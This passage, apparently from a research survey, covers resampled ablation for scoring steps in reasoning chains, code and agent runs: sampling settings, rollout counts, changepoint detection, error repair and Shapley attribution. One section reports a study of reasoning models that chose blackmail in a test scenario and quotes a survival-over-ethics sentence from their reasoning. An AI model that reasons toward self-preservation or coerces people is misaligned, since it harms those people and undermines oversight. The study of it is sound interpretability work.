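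As with masks, the analyst should resample with the settings that produced the output. The last two settings could not have produced the failing program.

Du and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 and Bogdan and colleagues at 0.6, both with top-p at 0.95. The difference in temperature could be another reason they disagree about how important computation steps are.

Raising the temperature can change a model's accuracy and output length substantially, in either direction. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut its average output from 10,248 tokens to 7,325, partly because the model got stuck in loops less often. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the same change lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on 60 maths problems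 from 66.7% to 60.0% and made its reasoning about 20% longer.

Two samplers with the same temperature and top-p settings can implement different policies if they apply those settings in a different order. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) shows that top-p admits more tokens as the temperature rises, unless the sampler picks the permitted tokens at temperature 1 and applies the higher temperature afterwards.

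Lowering the temperature to get less noisy scores is usually a mistake, because it also changes the quantity being measured. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a set of true/false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the model's average score is 2/3. Greedy decoding removes the noise but raises the average to 3/4, because the model is then always right on questions where its chance was above one half and always wrong where it was below. In a resampled ablation, greedy decoding also removes the alternatives that the analyst wants to compare.

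Some studies combine greedy decoding with sampling. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) generates the original response greedily, then samples continuations at a temperature of 0.7. This is a reasonable way to map a model's uncertainty, because it shows how a sampling policy would continue from points along the greedy path. It doesn't explain why a greedy system produced its output, since that system would produce the same step every time. To study such a system, the analyst has to force a different step and let the model continue greedily, which gives one outcome for each alternative.

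Greedy runs aren't perfectly repeatable either. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's greedy output changed from the 58th token onwards when the server processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that output also changed with the type and number of graphics processors, and recommends 32-bit arithmetic to reduce these differences.

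Commercial models may not let the analyst choose the sampling settings. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 models out of 205 that offer no temperature control, including a few that accept the parameter but ignore it. The analyst may also be unable to resample from partway through the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, its interface rejects reasoning blocks that a user has edited or partly dropped, so an analyst can't send back half of a block for the model to continue. Models with public weights avoid both problems.

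### The size of a step

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists several methods used to divide reasoning text into steps, including splitting it at tokens, sentences or blank lines, training or prompting the model to mark its own steps, and asking a model to divide the text afterwards.

Advantages along a run add up, so the score of a large step is the sum of the scores of the smaller steps inside it. Merging steps can therefore hide effects. If one sentence raises the success rate by 0.3 and the next lowers it by 0.3, a paragraph made up of those two sentences has a score of zero. Splitting steps can make the effects too small to detect. A paragraph with a score of 0.2 might consist of ten sentences that score 0.02 each, and no practical number of rollouts would detect any of them.

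Bogdan and colleagues chose sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. In a sample of 100 chains of reasoning, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 73.2% of paragraphs contained a single kind of mental process, compared with 89.0% of sentences. But splitting by sentence raised the average number of units from 111.7 to 182.3, and each unit needs its own batch of rollouts.

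A rule for splitting text into steps can also suit one model better than another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split text at blank lines, with a limit of eight steps, and had to exclude between 0% and 14% of the chains, depending on the model. These uneven exclusions make comparisons between models less reliable.

For code, a line or statement is a natural unit. *SemGuard* (2025), a system that corrects programs as a model writes them, returns to the start of a suspect line and resamples it. Tokens locate a choice more precisely but can be hard to interpret. In the example program, the policy has written `range(n` and can either close the bracket or add `+1` first. If the model's tokens divide there, the closing bracket gets the whole advantage of 0.6, and a programmer would learn more from seeing the line.

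Token probabilities can help to decide where to cut. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) calls a token a cutpoint if its probability is below 0.9, and divides text so that each segment contains about the same number of cutpoints. A segment without cutpoints should have an advantage near zero, because likely steps get low scores. This is only approximate for long segments, because 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have a joint probability of only 0.36. An uncertain token can also be harmless, as when a model in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* splits its probability between "company" and "company's". Only rollouts can distinguish such a token from a choice that affects the outcome.

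Evidence on the best step size is indirect. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scored blocks of a fixed number of tokens and used the scores to train a model to write less. On MATH-500, training with blocks of 350 tokens gave 86.5% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for blocks of 150. On a harder set, blocks of 650 did worse than blocks of 350. These are training results, so they don't show which block size gives the most accurate scores.

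### How many rollouts a comparison needs

Suppose that the success rate is 0.40 with a step kept and 0.50 with it resampled. With n rollouts in each set, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical sampling error, is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

For n = 100 this is √(0.49 / 100) = 0.07. The true gap of 0.10 is then only about 1.4 standard errors, and an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect it about 30% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, which is the usual target for statistical power, the analyst needs

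n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.10² ≈ 384

rollouts in each set. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The same formula gives very different numbers for other gaps:

| Success rates compared | Rollouts needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 0.40 and 0.70 | 39 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 94 |
| 0.40 and 0.50 | 384 |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 1,529 |
| 0.02 and 0.12 | 98 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many rollouts. Gaps between probabilities near 0 or 1 take fewer rollouts to detect because the outcomes vary less, although the formula is less accurate there. A hundred rollouts are therefore enough to find a step that decides the outcome, but not to rank steps whose effects are around 0.1. If a similarity filter discards half of the resampled set, the standard error in the first example rises from 0.07 to 0.086, though the gap is usually larger after filtering.

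More rollouts don't help when a claim about steps in general rests on few outputs. Miller separates the noise in a model's answers to each question from the variation between questions, and repeated sampling reduces only the noise. Related questions also carry less information than independent ones, and allowing for this tripled the standard error in an example with real data. Bogdan and colleagues' ranking of sentence types is based on ten problems, so the choice of problems is probably its main source of uncertainty.

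### Neighbouring scores share their errors

Using each batch of rollouts for two neighbouring scores halves the cost, but it also links their errors. With a hat for an estimate,

Âₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Âₜ₊₁ = V̂(sₜ₊₂) − V̂(sₜ₊₁)

The estimate V̂(sₜ₊₁) appears in both lines with opposite signs. Suppose the true success rate is 0.50 throughout, but the batch between steps 7 and 8 gives 0.58 by chance, which is unremarkable for 100 rollouts. If the batches on either side give exactly 0.50, step 7 scores +0.08 and step 8 scores −0.08, although neither has any effect. When all the batches are equally noisy, the errors of adjacent scores have a correlation of −0.5. Noise is therefore the first explanation to consider when a step that looks helpful is immediately followed by one that looks equally harmful.

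The same cancellation makes longer passages easier to assess. When the analyst adds the scores of ten consecutive steps, the intermediate batches cancel, so the sum has about the same standard error as a single score. The analyst can therefore be confident that a passage mattered but still be unsure which step was responsible.

### Hundreds of tests on one output

If an analyst tests each of 144 steps separately at the 5% level, about seven will look significant even if none has any effect. The steps with the highest scores probably also rank high partly by chance, so their effects will look too large.

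Du and colleagues measured how serious this is by splitting the 50 rollouts at each prefix into two halves, selecting steps with one half and checking them on the other. When each step was tested separately, only 10–36% of those that passed on the first half passed again on the second, and the average effect of the selected steps shrank to 15–59% of its first estimate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction that limits the expected share of false positives, controlled the errors but missed nearly all real effects. In simulations, it detected a jump of 0.2 in the success rate less than 5% of the time.

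Their alternative is changepoint detection, which assumes that the success rate stays level for long stretches and moves in occasional jumps. It works in three stages:

1. An algorithm called PELT divides the series of estimates into level stretches. It weighs how well the stretches fit the data against a penalty for each boundary. They set the penalty so that at most 2% of simulated flat series would get any boundary at all.
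2. For each boundary, they pool all the rollouts in the stretches on either side and compute the probability that the true jump is larger than 0.1. They keep the boundary if this probability is at least 0.95.
3. They discard the boundary if the data can't narrow its position down to one step.

This works because it pools rollouts across steps. Comparing two sets of 50 rollouts can reliably detect only a jump of about 0.28 or more, but a stretch of 25 steps contains 1,250 rollouts. When the outcome was whether a rollout's answer matched the original, PELT proposed 17,310 boundaries. The second stage kept 10,061 of them, and the third left the 7,563 consequential steps mentioned earlier. Between 97% and 99% of the selected steps passed again on the other half of the rollouts.

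The method is deliberately strict. In simulations, it detected about half of the jumps in success rate of 0.15, three quarters of those of 0.2 and nearly all of those of 0.3. A true jump only slightly above 0.1 will rarely reach a probability of 0.95, so the estimate that under 2% of steps are consequential is probably too low, because it misses steps with modest effects. The method is also unreliable when the success rate climbs gradually. In simulated climbs spread over five steps, it attributed the climb to a single step 81% of the time. Up to 13% of the series from the model in thinking mode showed signs of gradual climbs.

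Changepoint detection suits long reasoning better than short programs or molecules, because a six-line function or a molecule built from three fragments has too few neighbouring steps to pool. For these short outputs, the analyst needs several hundred rollouts at each prefix, but each rollout takes fairly little compute.

### What the rollouts cost

The 144 sentences of an average solution in the study by Bogdan and colleagues came to 4,208 tokens. On average, half of the text remains to be written after a randomly chosen sentence, so 100 rollouts per sentence come to

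144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens

for one solution, if the new continuations are about as long as the original. With 384 rollouts per sentence the total is about 116 million. Resampling at every token instead, with 100 rollouts each, would take about 885 million. Doubling the length of an output quadruples the cost, because there are twice as many steps and each rollout is twice as long. A program of 20 lines and 200 tokens needs only about 800,000 tokens for 400 rollouts per line, plus 8,000 runs of its tests.

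Bigelow and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token in their Forking Paths Analysis. Starting from a greedy answer, they sampled 30 continuations for each alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities. Analysing each answer took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars, so they analysed only 30 questions per task. A Bayesian changepoint model found at least one sudden shift in 63% of the answers on a word-puzzle task and in none of the answers on a coin-flipping task.

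Their sampling scheme draws 30 continuations from an alternative with a probability of 5%, whereas 100 ordinary rollouts would include that alternative about five times. This largely solves the shortage of alternatives that makes filtered scores noisy, but later sentence-level work gave up this advantage. The scheme requires a list of the alternatives and their probabilities, which a model provides for tokens but not for sentences.

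Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how many of these samples are needed. They generated 1.77 billion tokens on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, taking 200 samples per alternative at every token for one model and at every sentence for the other. Noise fell almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample count. With enough samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forks, so much of the jaggedness in smaller samples is sampling error. The 2024 work, which used 30 samples per alternative, described GPT-3.5's behaviour as quite chaotic. Some of that chaos may have been noise, though the newer study didn't test GPT-3.5.

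The study also offers a way to use fewer samples. It finds changepoints with PELT and then averages neighbouring estimates between them, giving closer ones more weight. The gain is largest when samples are scarce:

| Samples per alternative | Gain, every token | Gain, every fourth token | Gain, every sentence (reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1× | 5.0× | 4.9× |
| 30 | 7.3× | 3.3× | 3.1× |
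| 100 | 1.6× | 1.0× | 1.1× |

A gain of 7.3× means that 30 samples with smoothing are about as accurate as 219 without it. However, these gains are averages over whole outputs, most of which are flat. Near forks where the answer distribution shifts by at least 0.15, the gain disappears, and at 0.20 smoothing does slightly worse than the raw data. Smoothing therefore helps least at the steps an explanation would single out. The method's 90% intervals also contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, and the researchers advise against using them. An AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. It found that a widely available changepoint library can replace a user's cost function with its default without warning, so anyone repeating the analysis should check for this.

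A sensible compromise is to screen every step with a few rollouts, then confirm the candidates with more. For a solution of 144 sentences, 50 rollouts at each prefix make 7,200. If this picks out five candidates, 400 fresh rollouts from the prefixes just before and just after each one add 4,000. The total is 11,200, compared with 57,600 for 400 rollouts at every prefix. The final estimates must use only the fresh rollouts, because the old ones determined which steps were selected. Screening will still miss some steps with effects near 0.1.

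### What to report

Another researcher should be able to tell which policy an analysis examined and how uncertain its scores are. A report of a resampled ablation should state:

- the exact model and its numerical precision, with the temperature, top-p, any other truncation and the token limit, for both the original output and the rollouts;
- whether the original output was greedy or sampled, and how the analyst selected it;
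- the rule for dividing the output into steps, and how many steps it produced;
- the outcome, the number of rollouts at each prefix, and how many were invalid or removed by a filter;
- the standard error of each score, and whether neighbouring scores share a batch;
- how many steps the analyst tested, how the analysis limits false positives, and whether fresh rollouts confirmed the steps it names.

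A model may not run with the settings requested. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 for every model, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0, and the service for another model didn't report which value it had applied. The paper records these exceptions and the settings it left at the providers' defaults.

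## How regenerating later steps distorts the score

Even with the right sampling settings and enough rollouts, a precise score can point to the wrong step, because resampling a step also regenerates everything after it. The changes can be large and immediate. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed a web agent's first chosen action from its list of options and ran the task again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the pages it was on had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on what the policy does in the regenerated steps, a step's score can be too high, too low or assigned to a different step.

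### Later choices are drawn again

The simplest method compares the rollouts with the one output the analyst observed. The example program failed, so its observed failure rate is 1. Resampling either step 1 or step 2 lowers the rate to 0.4, a shift of 0.6, while resampling step 3 produces no shift. The harmless variable name therefore gets the same score as the faulty bound, as it did on raw pass rates.

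Shah identifies this problem in agent runs and concludes that the size of the shift isn't enough to locate the cause. *Causal Agent Replay* instead uses a "point-of-commitment" rule, which picks the latest step whose shift has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step at which choosing again could still rescue the run. In the example, the rule correctly picks step 2. It also found the decisive step in a synthetic three-step model, where the middle step determined the outcome and the last one had no effect.

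Comparing the rollouts from just before a step with those from just after it, as the advantage does, also removes the tie. The analyst only has to subtract each shift from the one before it, which gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for step 1, 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for step 2, and 0 for step 3. The tie arose because the baseline was the observed failure, which already includes the unlucky bound. Comparing step 1 with that baseline attributes the effect of the bound to the name, even though the policy had not yet chosen the bound at that step.

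The problem is less serious for training, where errors can average out over many runs. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a coding agent by returning to a few steps of each run, sampling a different action and finishing the run once. The score is the observed result minus the new one. For step 1 of the example, with failure as the outcome, this averages +0.6 over runs that failed and −0.4 over runs that passed. Since 40% of runs fail, the overall average is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0, which is correct. Someone explaining a single failed run sees only the +0.6, with no passing runs to offset it. Li and colleagues prove that the overall average is correct for a step fixed in advance, but point out that this no longer holds exactly when the method picks steps after seeing the whole run. Even so, with equal training time on the same hardware, the method raised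 the share of software issues solved from 36.7% to 41.7%.

*CausalFlow* can produce the same tie. It tries three replacements for a step and marks the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. If the policy rewrote the later steps each time, three harmless renamings of the accumulator would produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Most of the runs it repaired had only one or two responsible steps, so the problem may be milder. But on three of its four benchmarks, a model predicted the outcome of the edited run, so those results don't show what re-running the later steps would have done.

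One weakness of the point-of-commitment rule is that its answer depends on the number of rollouts. Suppose that after writing `range(n)` the policy corrects its mistake 2% of the time by ending with `return total + n`, which supplies the missing term. Resampling step 3 then has a true shift of 0.02. Shah puts a bootstrap interval on each shift, and an ordinary 95% interval of this kind excludes zero once about four rollouts succeed. With 50 rollouts that happens about 2% of the time, so the rule nearly always picks step 2, the faulty line. With 400 rollouts it happens about 96% of the time, so the rule usually picks step 3, which had only a 2% chance of fixing the fault. An analyst can prevent this by setting a minimum effect size in advance, for example 0.1.

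Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the success rate along 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using an average of 331 rollouts per run. They distinguish the decisive step, where the success rate drops most, from the point of no return, the first step from which the upper confidence bound on the success rate stays at or below 0.15. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

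Both quantities depend on sample size. Eight failures in a row put an upper bound of about 0.25 on the chance of success, which is too high to establish a point of no return, while 24 in a row lower it to about 0.10. The decisive step is harder to identify: when Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves fitted to the data, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. They prefer the point of no return because its error rate is known, though by their definition an agent could still have a 15% chance of success there. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the loss, so naming any single step as the cause would have been misleading.

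### Removed content comes back

Resampling later choices makes early steps look too important. But if the model brings back the removed content in a later step, the removed step looks less important than it is. For example, when the analyst resamples a line that sorts a list, a model that was already likely to sort the list may write a comment there and sort the list on the next line. The filter for different replacements accepts this rollout because the comment differs from the original line, even though the program still sorts the list.

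If the removed content comes back in 80% of the rollouts and then has its full effect, the measured score is a fifth of the true one. Likely steps are diluted by the same arithmetic, but here the analyst can detect the repetition only by searching the later text. Molecule generators that add the same fragment in a different order have the same problem.

Macar and colleagues measure how persistent a sentence is by removing it repeatedly:

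1. Resample from the sentence's position and let the model finish.
2. Find the new sentence that is most similar in meaning to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, go to that sentence, resample from there and add one to the count.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or when the count reaches a set limit.

The final count is the sentence's *resilience*. They measured resilience in the blackmail scenario for four reasoning models, using 20 runs from each model that had ended in blackmail. Sentences about the model's own survival, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Planning sentences were harder to remove.

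Resilience depends partly on how much text is left to generate. A sentence near the start of a long chain of reasoning is compared with perhaps a hundred new sentences, one of which may pass the threshold by chance, while a sentence near the end is compared with only a few. Comparisons between types of sentence are therefore fairer when the sentences come from similar positions. An analyst could also apply the procedure to a sentence from an unrelated run to see how often matches occur by chance.

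Counterfactual++ importance builds on these repeated removals. It compares the rollouts in which the content is gone for good with those that keep the sentence:

D(answers when no sentence from position i onwards resembles Sᵢ ‖ answers with Sᵢ kept)

Here Sᵢ is the removed sentence and D is the KL divergence. By this score, planning sentences stood out and survival sentences had almost no effect.

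Selecting rollouts by their later text can bias the score. Suppose that a planning sentence has no effect, and the model commits blackmail in 60 of 100 rollouts whether the analyst keeps the sentence or resamples it. A model that commits blackmail nearly always writes down the plan at some point, so suppose that all 60 of the resampled rollouts with blackmail state it later, along with 10 of the other 40. If the analyst counts only the 30 rollouts that never mention the plan, the blackmail rate seems to fall from 60% to zero, even though removing the sentence changed nothing.

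This casts more doubt on the high scores for planning than on the low scores for survival. Selection can easily create a large difference, but it could hide a real effect only by cancelling it almost exactly. A test that doesn't depend on later text also supports the survival result. Macar and colleagues inserted survival sentences into the reasoning, some written by hand and some resampled from the model, and the blackmail rate barely changed in either case.

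Their search procedure is milder than the formula suggests, because when the content returns, it goes back and draws again instead of discarding the rollout. Doing this at every recurrence is like masking the idea, and it estimates what would happen if the policy could never express it. But this intervenes on the whole continuation, so it measures the effect of the idea more than the effect of the single sentence. If the analyst drops rollouts that still contain the idea at the resampling limit, that reintroduces selection. The published algorithm also returns to the closest match instead of the first one, so a weaker restatement may survive earlier in the text.

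For programs, an analyst could replace the similarity score with a direct check, such as whether the code calls a sorting function anywhere. It also helps to report how often the content returned, and the outcomes when it did and when it didn't. If it returned in 70 of 100 rollouts, a reader will know that the filtered score is based on an unusual minority of them.

### Later steps repair the error

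A policy can also write a wrong step and correct it later. In a second version of the example, step 3 adds the missing term half of the time after `range(n)`, by ending with `return total + n`. The observed program is the same as before, so it does not include this repair. The failure rate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 both before and after step 1. It rises to 0.5 once the policy has written `range(n)`, and to 1 when step 3 leaves the error in place. The advantages for failure are therefore 0, 0.3 and 0.5.

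Step 3 now scores higher than the faulty line. The point-of-commitment rule also picks step 3, because resampling there makes half of the failed runs succeed. The filtered difference doesn't correct this, since it is 0.5 for step 2 and 1.0 for step 3.

The better the policy is at repairing the error, the less the error itself scores:

| Chance that step 3 repairs the error | Advantage of `range(n)` | Advantage of the unrepaired ending |
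|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

These numbers correctly show where this run lost its chance of success. When a policy nearly always catches the mistake, failing to catch it is the unusual event. Someone who wants to know where the bug entered the program needs a different answer, and research on agent failures often locates errors in this second way. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the failure, which is step 2 in both versions of the example.

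The best evidence on how far the two meanings diverge comes from process reward models, which researchers train to judge each step of a solution. Training requires many labelled steps, and human labels are expensive, so many researchers sample completions from each step instead. A common rule, used in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), counts a step as correct if any of eight completions reaches the right answer. In the repair version of the example, that rule would accept `range(n)` with probability 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%.

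They trained models on labels from three sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score there combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. They also used each model to choose the best of eight answers to a problem:

| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, all sets | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest set | Accuracy, best of eight |
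|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Completion labels gave the worst results for finding errors overall, though the best on grade-school problems. They were slightly better for choosing answers, as expected, since they measure the chance of a right answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the difference between the value after a step and the correctness of the step itself. The comparison with the judge is cleaner than the one with human labels because it used the same solutions. The human labels came from a separate dataset, so something other than the labelling method may explain part of their lead.

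Solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step test more directly for hidden errors. A model trained on an older public set of completion labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of these solutions, averaged over four problem sets, while one trained on the human labels found it in 38.2%. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where completions and the judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data remained.

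Repair also shifts the estimated location of an error in a predictable direction. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared completion labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions. On problems that the completing model usually solved, the completion labels tended to place the first error too late, probably because the model repaired the original mistake and failed only after more mistakes had accumulated. The labels placed errors too early mostly on problems that the model usually got wrong. A weak model can fail after a good step, which makes that step look like the cause. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) argues that models that reflect on their work make the labels even noisier because they correct themselves more often.

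The any-of-eight rule is much cruder than an advantage. In the repair example, it would almost certainly miss the faulty bound, while the advantage still gives the bound 0.3. Some researchers now use a relative measure. Ding and colleagues divide the success rate after a step by the model's success rate on the whole problem, and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) uses a similar ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63, which reflects the loss. But it still understates the effect, because the repaired runs count as successes.

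Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, remove those successes. A language model checks whether any later step in a successful completion explicitly corrects the step under study. If one does, the completion counts as a failure for the step under study. This raised F1 against human labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which of seven models produced the completions. The largest gain was from 0.521 to 0.685.

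An analyst who uses this method for resampled ablation must relabel both sets of rollouts. In the example, counting repaired programs as failures gives a failure rate of 1 with `range(n)` kept. In the resampled set, the policy draws `range(n)` again 40% of the time and repairs half of those programs, so relabelling raises the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.4. The difference is then 0.6, as in the version without repairs. Relabelling only the first set would give a difference of 0.8. The method also relies on a language model to recognise repairs. A repair like `return total + n` is easy to recognise, but a later function that silently compensates for an earlier one is harder.

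Judged labels don't necessarily explain an agent's failure better. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each of their failed coding runs, then measured the success rate before and after the marked steps. It didn't drop at 64 of 95 steps, or at five of the ten steps they checked from a human annotator. Some of these may be real mistakes that the agent would usually have recovered from. Others came too late to matter, since 43 of the 162 labels fell after the point of no return. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

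The measured values worked much better for deciding when to abandon a run and start again. In calculations on the measured curves, restarting at the points they indicated raised expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had carried on. A value suits this decision because the decision depends on the agent's prospects, but a programmer looking for the line to correct would still want to know about a mistake that the agent usually repairs.

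### Steps that fail only together

Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this case with a synthetic model that has two such steps and a third step that has no effect. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, because 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

In the observed run, both steps went wrong. Redrawing one step while holding the other at its wrong value lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two effects add up to 1.4, more than the total. If the other step is free to vary, holding one step at its wrong value raises the failure rate only from 0.09 to 0.3, an effect of 0.21. These two effects add up to 0.42, less than half of the total.

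Shah divides the effect with Shapley values, averaging over the orders in which the analyst could fix the steps. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in set S keep their observed values and the policy redraws the others. With two relevant steps there are two orders to average, so the first step receives

φ₁ = ½ × [v(step 1) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(step 2)]
= ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

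The second step receives the same value by symmetry. Using rollouts, Shah estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third step, for a total of 0.909. The result confirms that the estimator works when the steps don't constrain one another, as in this model.

The number of possible sets doubles with every step, so the estimator samples random orders and pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise. It also draws fresh rollouts each time a set comes up, because reusing the old ones would make the confidence intervals too narrow. This still takes many rollouts. For a run of 20 steps, one order requires 21 values of v, or 1,050 rollouts at 50 per value, so a hundred orders require 105,000.

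Advantages also add up to the total, but they divide it differently. In Shah's model, the first wrong step raises the failure rate from 0.09 to 0.3 and the second raises it from 0.3 to 1, so they score 0.21 and 0.70. Advantages are Shapley values restricted to one order, the order of generation. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) developed this kind of restriction for ordinary prediction models in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Their version uses only orders in which causes come before their effects, so a single order may remain if the full causal order is known.

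The restriction has a drawback. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) recommends the asymmetric version when there is a clear order in time, but warns that it is sensitive to causal links of zero strength. Shah's model has such a link, because the first step comes before the second but has no influence on it. The order alone makes their scores 0.21 and 0.70. If the policy had written the two steps in the opposite order, the scores would swap. Equal shares seem fairer here because the steps play identical roles.

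Equal treatment causes trouble when later steps depend on earlier ones. Averaging over all orders means sometimes holding a late step while redrawing an early one. In the example program, this can combine `s = 0` with `total += i`, and the program crashes. Frye and colleagues give a similar case from census data, where splicing two records can produce a husband who has never married. If crashes count as failures, the scores come out as follows. The passing program is the one with `total` and `range(n+1)`, scored by its chance of passing:

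| | Step 1: name | Step 2: bound | Step 3: body and return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing program, all orders | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Failing program, generation order | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Passing program, all orders | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.18 |
| Passing program, generation order | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the passing program, the variable name receives more than half as much credit as the correct loop bound. The name's credit comes entirely from programs that the policy would never write. The third step looks harmful because redrawing the name while keeping that step fixed crashes the program.

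Frye and colleagues avoid impossible combinations by using conditional Shapley values. For a generated sequence, this means infilling, which gives the right scores here but reintroduces the leakage described earlier. Shapley values over all orders are therefore safest for steps the analyst can swap freely, such as independent settings in a configuration file. For most code and molecules, generation order is the better default.

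An analyst can still look for joint effects without splicing by forcing an alternative at the first step, letting the policy continue from there, and measuring the effect of the second step after both the original first step and the alternative. In Shah's model, a wrong second step raises the failure rate by 0.7 after a wrong first step and does not change it after a right one. If the policy would plausibly choose the alternative, all of these rollouts start from prefixes that it could have generated.

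## Separating a step's direct effect from its effect through later steps

Regeneration distorts a step's score because the score combines what the step does in the finished output with what the policy writes as a result of it. Causal inference has standard definitions for separating these two effects. These definitions work well for some outputs but give meaningless results for others, including most programs.

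### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let a be the observed step and a′ an alternative, with the same prefix before both. Write L(a) for the later steps that the policy writes after a, and g(a, L) for the outcome of an output that combines step a with later steps L. Changing a to a′ then has three effects:

- total: E[g(a′, L(a′))] − E[g(a, L(a))]
- direct: E[g(a′, L(a))] − E[g(a, L(a))]
- indirect: E[g(a, L(a′))] − E[g(a, L(a))]

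Resampled ablation measures the total effect, which is how the outcome would have changed if the policy had chosen differently at this step. The direct effect is the result of editing only that step in the finished output, which matters to a programmer about to change a single line. The indirect effect is the result of keeping the original step but replacing the later steps with those the policy would have written after the alternative.

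These definitions work for the faulty loop bound in the example program. Changing `range(n)` to `range(n+1)` makes the failing program pass whether or not the policy rewrites step 3, because the policy writes the same step 3 after either bound. The total and direct effects on passing are therefore both 1, and the indirect effect is 0.

The variable name is harder. Take the correct program, and suppose the bound stays at `range(n+1)` throughout:

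| Step 1 | Later steps use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `total = 0` | `total` | passes |
| `s = 0` | `s` | passes |
| `s = 0` | `total` | crashes |
| `total = 0` | `s` | crashes |

The total effect of the new name is 0, as it should be. The direct effect compares the first row with the third and comes to −1, and the indirect effect compares the first with the fourth and is also −1. They don't add up to the total. The correct identity, which goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change:

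total(a → a′) = direct(a → a′) − indirect(a′ → a)

Here that gives 0 = −1 − (−1). The identity holds, but both terms depend on the crash in the third row, which comes from a program the policy would never generate. The analyst cannot tell this from the arithmetic.

Direct effects are more trustworthy when the later steps make sense with either version of the step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of effect in census records that Llama 3 8B wrote for 114 fictional people. Each record gave the person's sex early on, then details such as marital status and occupation, and then income. The researchers switched the sex in each record. To measure the total effect, they let the model rewrite everything after it. To measure the direct effect, they kept the entries between sex and income and let the model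 rewrite only from income onwards.

With both methods, changing "male" to "female" left most men's incomes the same or lowered them, and the reverse change left most women's incomes the same or raised them. The total effect varied more from person to person than the direct effect. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the two groups would not have revealed the effect. Keeping the intermediate entries is reasonable here because a man or a woman can hold any of the occupations listed, but few lines of a program are as independent of each other.

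### Replaying the same random draws

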